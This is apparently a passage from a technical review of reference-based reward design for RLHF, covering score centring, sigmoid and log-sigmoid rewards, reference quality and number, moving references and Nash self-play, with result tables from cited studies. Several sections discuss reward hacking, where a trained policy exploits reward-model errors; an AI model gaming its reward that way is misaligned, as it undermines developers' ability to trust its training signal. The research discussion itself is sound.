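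In another experiment, the researchers trained similar versions on 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and tested them on the original 378 prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter version with correct means selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than a Bradley–Terry model's. The two models differed in their whole loss and training settings, so the offset may not account for the full difference. Centring lowered the rating by 0.14 with correct means and 0.16 with the term omitted, but by only 0.07 with shuffled means. The smaller drop would make sense if the offsets learned from shuffled means held less useful information.

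*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on user reactions instead of comparisons. Another language model labelled 186,000 responses from real conversations by level of user satisfaction, based on the users' follow-up messages. The reward model learned to predict this level on a scale from 1 to 4, so its scores have the same zero point for every prompt.

The researchers tested WildReward on 948 responses to different queries, measuring how often a response that satisfied its user scored above one that did not. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on comparisons, but the test labels came from much the same process as its training labels, which could explain part of the advantage. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward's raw scores selected a set of responses rated 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and that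 centring the scores lowered the rating by 0.165 points.

Having annotators compare responses to different prompts could also determine the offsets, because the two offsets would no longer cancel in the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes such comparisons for another reason. Under its assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, so annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

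### Choosing prompts and choosing responses

Score differences between prompts don't help pick the best response to a single prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels used to check them.

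Across all responses, the scores and labels correlated at 0.47. Within prompts the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. The variance shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses, which is what a developer needs when filtering a pool of responses to different prompts. Landesberg did not test such filtering.

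The correlation for uncentred scores can overstate how well a judge chooses between responses to one prompt and still be a fair guide to how well it chooses between prompts. Centring removes the part of the score that helps to choose between prompts and leaves the part that helps to choose between responses to the same prompt.

### When quality hardly differs between prompts

Offsets can help select better responses only if some prompts have better responses than others. Differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in human ratings in HelpSteer but almost none in HelpSteer2, so the large differences between prompts in the reward models' scores on HelpSteer2 should mostly be noise.

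Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested centring on HelpSteer2 by subtracting the score of the only other rated response to the same prompt. The correlation between scores and ratings rose slightly for four models, by up to 0.03, and fell for the other two, by up to 0.07. On HelpSteer, a similar subtraction lowered the correlation for all six models, by 0.08 to 0.15.

Centring still did not select better responses on HelpSteer2, where the mean rating of the top 30% fell by 0.01 to 0.24. For all six models, it did reduce the share of kept responses that were the worse of their pair, and for some it halved or nearly halved that share. But a single other response is a noisy reference. Separately sampled references would test the method more fairly, and the paper reports no such test on HelpSteer2.

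The two datasets may differ partly because of how people rated the responses. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses independently, while HelpSteer2's rated the responses to a prompt one after another, which may have encouraged them to judge each response against the other. The datasets also had different raters and sources of responses, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

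Fixed cut-offs on raw scores did not transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. A developer who relies on raw scores would need to set a new cut-off for each dataset.

Prompt offsets should also distort comparisons between language models that answered different prompts, because a model could score higher simply by receiving prompts with high offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different subsets of prompts and compared the resulting rankings with those of a 70-billion-parameter judge that had seen every model's answers to all the prompts. Centring slightly improved agreement with the judge for some reward models and reduced it for none, but every confidence interval included zero.

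### Does better selection lead to better training?

These experiments all select from existing responses. Subtracting the reference score leaves the best policy unchanged, so the losses on HelpSteer do not imply that centring harms reinforcement learning.

Reference-relative scores could matter for a developer who filters data before fine-tuning. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of a training pool by raw score and, separately, by centred score. The two sets shared a little under half of their items. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with direct preference optimisation, and two language models judged the results.

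The judges did not prefer either trained model over the other. Each trained model won only 50% to 51% of its comparisons with the model before training. When the order of the two responses was swapped, one judge gave the same verdict on 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on only 8% to 12%. Training improved the models so little, and the judges were so inconsistent, that the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit from either way of selecting the data.

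## How good should the reference be?

A reference works best when the policy's responses sometimes beat it and sometimes lose to it. If it is too weak, almost every response wins, and if it is too strong, almost every response loses, so the win probability barely separates good responses from bad ones. Two training experiments varied reference quality directly. In one, the best results came from references well above the starting model's typical response. In the other, the strongest references available left the policy worse than before training.

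### The references in use

Each kind of reference gives a win a different meaning.

| Reference | What a win means | Policy's results when training starts |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary response from the SFT model | Better than a typical attempt by the starting model | Wins half the time on average |
| A high percentile of the SFT model's responses, or the best of several | Better than one of the starting model's good attempts | Loses more often than it wins |
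| A canned refusal, for harmlessness | Less harmful than declining to answer | Depends on the prompt |
| A human-written or top-rated answer | Better than an answer that a person wrote or that raters liked | Depends on the writer or the raters |
| A stronger model's answer | Better than what the stronger model wrote | Usually loses |

These labels are only a rough guide to how hard a reference is to beat. A human-written reference can be easy to beat. People preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Top-rated answers, like those *Echo-N1* took from its preference data, are only as good as the pool they come from.

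A percentile is also a poor measure of difficulty on its own. Suppose the SFT model's rewards on each prompt follow a normal distribution, which puts the 85th percentile about one standard deviation above the mean. On a prompt where the standard deviation is 1, an average response has a win probability of 0.26 against a reference at that percentile. On a prompt where it is 3, the win probability is 0.04.

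A percentile is a number, so it can serve as the reference for a scalar reward model but not for a pairwise judge, which needs a text to read. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, from ByteDance, describes the usual substitute, which is to sample n responses from the SFT model and keep the one that a scalar reward model scores highest. On average, the best of five is at about the 83rd percentile and the best of 30 at about the 97th. According to the paper, a perfect human-written answer for each prompt would be ideal but would make it hard to add more prompts. The paper also argues that a judge is more reliable when the reference resembles the responses it is compared with, which favours the SFT model over other sources.

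In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long texts, using references collected from stronger models. They gathered answers to each prompt from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, as well as from the starting model.

### References that are too weak or too strong

The table uses two responses to the same prompt whose rewards differ by one logit (one unit of log odds). It shows how much of that gap remains after applying each function, with the pair at different distances from the reference.

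| Position of the pair | Centred scores | Win probabilities | Gap after the sigmoid | Gap after the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 logits above the reference | 6 and 7 | 0.998 and 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 logits above | 3 and 4 | 0.953 and 0.982 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Level with it, one response above | 0 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| Level with it, one response below | −1 and 0 | 0.269 and 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.620 |
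| 3 logits below | −4 and −3 | 0.018 and 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.970 |
| 6 logits below | −7 and −6 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

With the sigmoid, a reference that is 3 logits too strong reduces the separation between two responses as much as one that is 3 logits too weak. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the better response's odds relative to the other tenfold when the pair is level with the reference. The increase is 34% when the pair is 3 logits away and 2% when it is 6 logits away.

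When the reference is far too strong, the log-sigmoid keeps almost the whole gap, so training proceeds as it would on the raw reward. The policy still learns, but it loses the protection against reward hacking that the curve was supposed to provide. Under the sigmoid, too strong a reference slows learning instead.

Win-or-lose verdicts from a pairwise judge behave like the sigmoid. If a share p of the policy's responses beat the reference, two random responses get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.9 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which selects problems for reinforcement learning, derives a similar result for GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. After division by the group's standard deviation, the average size of the advantage is

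2√( p(1 − p) )

which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. The paper uses this quantity as an estimate of how much the model can learn from a problem. It measures the size of the update, however, and a large update built on wrong verdicts is no help.

The formula treats weak and strong references alike, but the two errors develop differently during training. As the policy improves, it moves away from a reference that is slightly too weak and towards one that is slightly too strong. The ByteDance paper argues for good references on this basis, because they let the policy go from worse than the reference to better than it, instead of starting out better and improving further.

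### Wang and colleagues' reasons for the 85th percentile

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a reference used with the log-sigmoid. It should represent a good response, the policy should be able to reach it, and the reward model should still make meaningful predictions at that level. They found the 85th percentile of the SFT model's rewards to be a good default for helpfulness. The policy starts from the SFT model, and about 15% of that model's responses score at least that high, so the policy can reach the reference on every prompt. Whether the reference represents a good response depends on the SFT model.

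The two models that estimate this percentile from the prompt give a reference reward of

predicted mean + s × predicted standard deviation

where s sets the percentile (about 0.7 for the 75th and 1 for the 85th). This makes it easy to change the level without sampling again. It also assumes normally distributed rewards, which can fail. Suppose the SFT model solves a maths problem 10% of the time, and correct answers score 5 while wrong ones score 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the formula puts the 85th percentile at about 2, although the true one is 0. In this case the error does no harm, because a reference of 2 separates right from wrong answers well.

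They considered a canned refusal a good enough reference for harmlessness. It would be a poor one for helpfulness, since almost any attempt to answer is more helpful. Even for harmlessness, the reward keeps rising as responses become more harmless than the refusal. An equally harmless response has a win probability of 0.5, and raising that to 0.98 adds 0.67 to the log-sigmoid reward.

When they optimised helpfulness and harmlessness together, they chose lower references because the two goals conflict, which makes the policy less likely to reach the flat part of either curve early. For picking the best of many samples, they used the SFT median for both qualities, because equal weights had worked best when they added the raw rewards. In reinforcement learning, the best raw-reward weight on helpfulness was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile to maintain the incentive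 to improve helpfulness for longer. They describe these settings as probably not optimal. Their ablation compares the 85th percentile with having no reference, so it doesn't test whether the 70th or the 95th would do better.

### Weak and strong anchors in model rankings

People who build leaderboards face a similar choice. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare each model with one fixed model, called the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of anchor affects the ranking in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in total. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with a single anchor, trying each of the 22 models in turn.

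The table shows four anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last two columns give Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses.

| Anchor | Informative comparisons | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
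|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (the strongest model) | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (a weak model) | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| Gemma 3 27B (a middling model) | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini (the most informative anchor) | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |

A comparison against the anchor is informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts on a five-step scale from a clear loss to a clear win. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the others ranked. Across the 22 anchors, differences in informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

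The strongest model was the worst anchor by that measure for all five judges. Results for weak anchors varied more across judges. Llama 4 Maverick was among the worst for three judges but better than average for the other two, whose rankings of the models also differed. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, the old, weak Falcon 40B was the worst anchor, with an agreement of 0.600 compared with 0.964 for the best.

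Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all pairs, the best judge's agreement with the human ranking was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's. For a given judge, agreement was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst. The comparison somewhat favours the anchors, because there were 22 of them and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more options. The results still show that a careless choice of anchor can undo the benefit of a good judge.

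The paper also calculates how many prompts a ranking needs. Call a prompt informative if it separates the two models being compared. If one model does better on 55% of informative prompts, a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benchmark must then contain 1,012 prompts if 61% are informative, or 1,372 if only 45% are. Arena-Hard has 750, which is too few in either case. If the better model wins on 60% of informative prompts, the totals fall to 251 and 341. With an average share of informative prompts, taking the strength of each verdict into account reduces the total needed at the 55% win rate from 1,143 to 930.

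### From ranking models to training one

The same information is lost in training, where verdicts cannot separate two sampled responses that both lose to the reference, just as they cannot separate two models that both lose clearly to the anchor on a prompt. In the paper, estimates of anchor informativeness from only ten prompts and at least three models correlated with the full results at 0.86 or more. A developer could run a similar check by sampling a few SFT responses to some of the training prompts and counting how many beat each candidate reference.

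The advice to pick a mediocre model does not carry over so directly to training. In the study, "mediocre" means near the middle of 22 different models, whereas training compares responses from a single policy. The closest equivalent is a response of middling quality for that policy, which at the start of training is an ordinary SFT response. A model in the middle of a leaderboard could be far better or worse than that.

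Saturation also doesn't help a leaderboard, because comparisons that fail to separate models don't help rank them. In training, some saturation is deliberate, because it reduces the incentive to pursue scores in a range where the reward model is less reliable. The most informative reference for ranking models may therefore not be the safest one for training.

Finally, the study's verdicts discard most of the information about how far a response fell short. A scalar reward model keeps this information, and so does the training reward if it uses the log-sigmoid. With the sigmoid, the gaps between rewards can be small, but GRPO can restore them when it divides by the standard deviation. It cannot recover a difference between two identical verdicts, so strong references should hurt win-or-lose rewards the most.

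### Training with weaker and stronger references

The ByteDance researchers varied the references while training a small in-house model with PPO. A pairwise judge compared each new response with the reference in both orders, and the reward was the average of the two probabilities. The references ranged from the worst of five SFT responses to the best of 50. The second and third columns of the table assume that the SFT model's rewards are normally distributed. They show, in standard deviations, where such references would lie in that distribution and how much they would vary.

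| Reference | Average position | Spread | Overall score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 40.1 |
| One random response | 0.0 | 1.0 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 41.2 |

From the best of five onwards, the score rises by a point and then falls by half a point. The paper attributes the decline to the scalar reward model that picks the references, which is more likely to pick an overrated response when it has more candidates to choose from. The decline is weak evidence that the references had become too strong, since the best of 50 is only about 0.2 standard deviations above the best of 30.

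The differences are small, and the paper gives one score per setting without an error estimate. Between the best of 30 and the best of 50, the reasoning score fell from 43.3 to 39.9 while the mathematics score rose from 37.3 to 38.2. The single random reference had the lowest overall score but the highest coding score, 18.6.

Lei and colleagues tested references with a wider range of quality. Their judge, Qwen-Plus, gave a response 1 for a win against the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The table shows WritingBench scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with PPO.

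| References used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| The starting model's own responses | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

The paper attributes the results with the weakest and strongest references to saturation. It says the policy soon won almost every comparison against the starting model's own responses and stopped improving, while it won too rarely against the best answers early in training. The scores support this explanation only for the best answers. Training against the starting model's responses led to a score just 0.18 below the highest, which is less than the variation between repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus run (0.23).

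A lack of wins alone can't explain the failure with the best answers. If the policy had learned nothing, its score would have stayed near 83.71. Instead it fell by 1.2 points, so training must have made the policy worse. With very few wins, a handful of mistaken verdicts or errors in the critic could have had a large influence. The paper describes the training as destabilised.

Two features of the experiment made strong references unusually hard to beat. Lei and colleagues chose the training prompts with the widest gap between the best available answer and the starting model's. They also always showed the judge the policy's response second, knowing that judges tend to favour the first. A bias of one logit would have the same effect as making the reference one logit stronger.

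Selecting prompts this way did help when the references came from Qwen-Plus. Training on the selected prompts gave a score of 86.98, compared with 85.91 without selection and 86.29 when the researchers selected the prompts that the starting model handled worst. Prompts with much room for improvement can therefore be valuable, provided that matching the reference requires only part of that improvement.

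Both experiments used pairwise judges. Fu and colleagues ran the nearest test with a scalar reward model, using the shifted curve σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. This is equivalent to making every reference 3 logits stronger and the sigmoid three times as steep. Training started slowly, which is consistent with the saturation table. The later reward hacking also makes sense, because the curve is steepest where a response has a predicted win probability of 0.95 against an ordinary SFT response, and the judged win rate in the same study dropped at a level of about 0.8. A strong reference can therefore put the greatest incentive where the reward model is least reliable, a problem that Wang and colleagues' third condition is meant to prevent. Because the slope changed too, we can't tell from this run how much of the harm came from the shift.

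### When some references are better than others

A reference policy may have the right average quality and still produce a poor response to a particular prompt. Suppose the SFT model's rewards have the same distribution on two prompts, but one reference happens to score 2 logits above the average and the other 2 logits below it. An average response then has a win probability of 0.12 on the first prompt and 0.88 on the second.

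A group average or an accurate critic cancels the easy wins, so they do not directly teach the policy anything. The harm comes from the slope, which under the sigmoid is 0.105 for both prompts at that point, less than half the maximum. Under the log-sigmoid, the slope is 0.88 on the prompt with the good reference and 0.12 on the other, so the same improvement gains the policy about seven times as much on the first prompt. An unlucky draw can therefore leave very little training signal on a prompt where the policy still has much to learn.

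In the ByteDance results, a single random reference did worse than the worst of five, although its average quality was higher. The paper attributes this to uneven quality, since one random response varies more than the worst or best of a set. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst and best of five vary equally, so the 0.6-point difference between their scores reflects only the difference in average quality. The average quality of a single response is exactly halfway between theirs, so the score would be 40.4 if only average quality mattered, but it was 39.2. On this reading, unevenness lowered the score by 1.2 points, twice the effect of lowering reference quality by 2.3 standard deviations. This estimate relies on three scores that may each be off by a substantial fraction of a point.

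Scores were higher when the reference was the best of 30 candidates rather than the best of five. Choosing from more candidates makes the references both better and more even, so either change could explain the rise. When the researchers plotted final performance against measures of quality and evenness, both based on the judge's win rates, performance fell as either got worse.

Uneven references also add noise to the advantages when the critic sees only the prompt, so the ByteDance team let the critic read the reference as well. That version scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher on five of six skills and 0.4 points lower on instruction following. But the prompt-only critic had a second disadvantage. It learned from a scalar model trained to imitate the judge, and the team attributes its lower scores to that imitation.

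Selecting the best of several responses, or predicting a percentile from the prompt, reduces the unevenness that comes from chance. Neither corrects for prompts where the SFT model is consistently weak and even its best response may be easy to beat. References from another model would be weak on different prompts, which may partly explain why changing the reference policy in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments changed the quality of the selected responses.

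## How many references are needed, and should they change during training?

With a scalar reward model, one to five references per prompt seem to be enough. A judge that gives only win-or-lose verdicts needs more, and in the only study that varied the number, 8 or 16 references gave most of the benefit. It is less clear whether the references should change during training. References from the current policy stay hard to beat as the policy improves, and in one experiment they led to much better summaries than references from the SFT model. But they also remove the reward saturation that can delay reward hacking.

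### Sampling noise

A reference sampled at random may be unusually good or bad for its prompt, which shifts the centred score of every response to that prompt. Averaging the rewards of several references reduces this shift. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have standard deviation s, the mean reward of n independent references has standard deviation s/√n. The last column of the table assumes that new responses vary as much as the references do.

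| Number of references | Standard deviation of their mean reward | Extra variance in the centred score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s | 100% |
| 3 | 0.58 s | 33% |
| 5 | 0.45 s | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 s | 10% |

Most of the noise reduction comes from the first few references. GRPO cancels the shift in the centred score when all responses in a group share the same references, so this noise matters mainly for PPO. If developers generate the references once and store them, the shift for each prompt stays the same throughout training. A critic could learn it over repeated passes through the data, but has little chance to do so in a single pass.

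### Two ways to average

With several references, averaging the separate win probabilities gives a different result from applying the sigmoid once to the centred score. The table compares the two methods when the references score −2 and 2.

| Reward of the response | Average of the win probabilities | Sigmoid of the centred score | Slope of the average | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
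| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.121 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.134 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.054 | 0.018 |

Averaging the probabilities gives a curve that rises more gradually and saturates later. At a reward of 4, this curve is three times as steep as the sigmoid of the centred score, so training more strongly encourages further improvement in responses that already beat both references.

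Averaging the win probabilities gives the same expected reward for any number of references, so adding references only reduces noise. With the other method, adding references also changes the expected reward. Suppose the reference rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and a response scores 2 points above their mean. Its expected reward is 0.78 with one reference and approaches 0.88 as the number of references grows. Fu and colleagues average the probabilities, so varying the number of references in their tests doesn't change the training objective.

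### One to ten references with a scalar reward model

PAR uses ten references per prompt by default. Fu and colleagues also trained with fewer, down to one, and concluded that one is enough because the reward and win-rate curves were similar. Their test set had at most 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and they could have missed a small benefit from more references.

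Shen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with one, three and five samples from the SFT model. They subtracted the samples' mean reward and did not apply a sigmoid. The first three result columns show the method's lead over PPO in percentage points. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and people voted on the ties. The remaining columns show how often the reward model UltraRM scored the method's responses higher than PPO's.

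| Samples per prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | UltraRM, Anthropic dialogues | UltraRM, summaries | UltraRM, PKU safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

The paper concludes that more samples work better, and that with only one sample, noise offset the gain on helpfulness and summaries. The evidence for using more than three samples is weak. Each lead in the first three columns comes from about 100 prompts and has a standard error of 7 to 9 points. UltraRM's average score was highest with three samples on all three datasets.

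The leads of 3.0 and 15.0 on summaries are also uncertain, because the percentages printed beside them show PPO ahead by those amounts. UltraRM preferred the new method in both cases, so the wins and losses are probably swapped in the paper.

PAR's sigmoid may partly explain why PAR worked with one reference while contrastive rewards seemed to need three. The sigmoid prevents an extreme reference from changing the reward by more than 1, whereas an unbounded centred score can change by any amount.

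### Why win-or-lose verdicts need more references

Subtracting a reference's score from a scalar reward doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. If the reward instead comes from win-or-lose verdicts, two responses get different rewards only if they beat different numbers of references. With n references, there are only n + 1 possible rewards, so a single reference allows two.

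Suppose the references' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge always picks the response with the higher reward. One new response is exactly average. The table shows how often its reward would differ from that of a response 0.5 or 0.1 points better.

| Number of references | Reward levels | Separates a gap of 0.5 | Separates a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
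| 1 | 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 5 | 57% | 15% |
| 8 | 9 | 82% | 28% |
| 16 | 17 | 97% | 48% |
| 256 | 257 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Sixteen references are enough to detect the larger gap almost every time. Hundreds would also detect very small gaps, but real judges often get such close comparisons wrong.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with RRC, which rewards a response for each reference it beats. They used three-billion-parameter judges and groups of 8 or 16 responses. Performance had improved substantially by the time they used 8 or 16 references, but it levelled off or fell slightly with 256. They suggest that it is hard to keep so many references diverse.

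Repetition among references could explain why the gains stopped but not the decline, because extra samples from the same policy only make the estimated win rate more precise. The decline may be chance, or it may come from how RRC combines rewards. When the policy reasons before answering, RRC gives a reward of 1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for each win. Wins can add up to 0.8 with eight references and up to 25.6 with 256, which would make the formatting reward almost irrelevant unless each win was worth less in the larger setting.

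The number of judge queries grows with the number of references. Comparing eight responses with eight references takes 64 queries per prompt, whereas comparing the eight responses with one another takes 28. With eight responses, using references takes fewer queries only if there are three or fewer references, although the paper describes references as the more efficient option. Measured training time was still shorter with references, at 10.6 hours versus 13.2.

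### References from the current policy

A fixed reference policy lets developers generate every reference before training. Developers can instead take references from the policy as it changes during training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared RRC with a probability-based baseline that does this, using one reference per prompt.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) instead picks one response at random from the current group and compares the others with it. This method was used to train a 32-billion-parameter base model for creative writing without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so there was no SFT model to supply references. Using a single reference also saves queries, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out. A group of 16 needs 15 comparisons, rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that comparing responses with the same reference makes the rewards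 more consistent than pairing them at random.

The drawback is that the chosen response may be the best or worst in its group. In a group of 16 without ties, this happens one time in eight, and a consistent judge then gives the other 15 responses the same verdict.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which amounts to scoring responses against references that change during training. If the score is only a difference in rewards, the choice between fixed and changing references does not affect which policy is best. The choice does matter if the difference is then passed through a sigmoid or converted to a win or loss.

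### Do moving references make the target drift?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue for fixed references on the grounds that moving ones make training unstable. As the policy improves, so do its references, and the reward for an unchanged response falls. The gradient of the average reward then has two terms:

E[ r(y) ∇log π(y|x) ] + E[ ∇r(y) ]

The first term makes high-reward responses more likely. The second term appears because r now depends on the policy's weights through the references. The paper calls this second term "baseline drift" and says it increases the gradient's variance.

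The reward for an unchanged response falls. Suppose response A beats response B with probability 0.9, and the references come from a policy that produces only these two responses.

| How often the policy writes A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Both rewards fall by 0.12, so subtracting the group average cancels the change. With more than two responses, the gaps between their rewards can also change, and subtracting the average does not cancel that.

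PPO and GRPO treat rewards as fixed numbers and never calculate the second gradient term, so it doesn't cause instability in practice. Including it would stop the policy from learning. When the response and its references are independent samples from the same policy, the policy wins exactly half of its comparisons on average, whatever its weights are, so the gradient of that average is zero and the two terms cancel.

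If the references are updated during training, the average reward stays near 0.5 and no longer shows progress. With fixed references, the average reward estimates the win rate over the reference policy.

The RRC experiments compare the two approaches indirectly. One version counts a response's wins against the other current samples, and the other counts its wins against fixed references. Across six pairs of training runs without repeated voting, each tested on five benchmarks, the version with fixed references scored higher in 25 of 30 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, each version scored higher three times. The result favours fixed references, but in the other version each response faced seven opponents instead of eight, and the opponents differed slightly between responses. The benchmark results are also not independent, because each trained model contributes five of them.

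### When the policy outgrows its references

The main argument for changing the reference during training is that a fixed one becomes too easy to beat. If a policy wins 94% of its comparisons on every prompt, all eight responses will win in about 61% of groups, and the comparisons in those groups give GRPO no training signal.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains a model on operations-research problems, also changes its comparison point during training, though that point is an expected reward rather than a reference response. It reuses each batch of responses for several updates and recalculates the expected reward for the current policy, because a correct answer becomes less unusual as the policy improves.

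With a sigmoid, moving references also keep the incentive to improve from fading. Suppose the policy's typical response has risen 3 points above the SFT model's. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.045 with an SFT reference but 0.25 with a reference from the current policy. The steeper slope helps if the reward model is still accurate at that level, but otherwise it gives the policy a strong incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. PAR appears to delay reward hacking by letting the incentive fade, so moving references could undo its main benefit. Fu and colleagues used only fixed references, so their experiments do not test this.

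### Self-play

Self-play takes the idea furthest by always comparing the policy with itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to write the preferred response. Nash-MD searches for the Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

The algorithm can mix the current policy with the SFT model to produce its references:

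π_ref(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1−w) π_SFT(y|x)^w

Reference responses can come from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the fixed SFT model. A weight of 0 on the SFT model is self-play, and a weight of 1 uses only the SFT model. If there are two possible responses, and the current policy writes response A 80% of the time while the SFT model writes it 20% of the time, a weight of 0.25 produces A 67% of the time. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) suggests that the equilibrium policy from self-play may be more robust because it is less tailored to one set of opponents, but that using the SFT model may also have benefits because it keeps the policy close to the original data.

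Munos and colleagues tested several weights on summarization, using a learned preference model for the rewards and a KL penalty in every run. They then used PaLM 2 Large to compare the trained policies. The table gives their win rates.

| Weight on the SFT model | Against the SFT model | Against the self-play policy | Against the policy trained on fixed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 78.9% |
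| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| 1 (fixed references) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 50.0% |

Every run with some weight on the current policy beat the run with fixed references. Giving the SFT model a small share worked best, although the order among the lower weights is irregular. Two further runs took references from a moving average of past policies. The policy trained with the faster-moving average beat the fixed-reference policy 74.3% of the time, and the policy trained with the slower average beat it 64.0% of the time.

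The policy with fixed references was trained to beat the SFT model, but the self-play policy beat that model more often. Saturation can explain this, whereas a bad choice of goal cannot. As the policy wins more often, the reward for further improvement shrinks while the KL penalty stays at full strength. A policy trained with an ordinary scalar reward, which does not saturate, was about as good as the self-play policy, winning 51.1% of comparisons with it, and won 85.2% of comparisons with the fixed-reference policy.

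The experiment did not compare the policies at equal distances from the SFT model, so self-play may have won partly because its policy moved further. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the Nash methods. They say this could explain why some of their results differ from those of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, which tuned each algorithm separately. They also caution that they did not aim to show that any method was superior.

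Self-play also has a theoretical weakness when preferences run in a circle, because the policy may oscillate around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. After T updates, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most

8 / ( τ²(T + 1) )

where τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The proof assumes that the policy can set each response's probability separately and that the algorithm knows the exact preferences, neither of which is true when training a language model.

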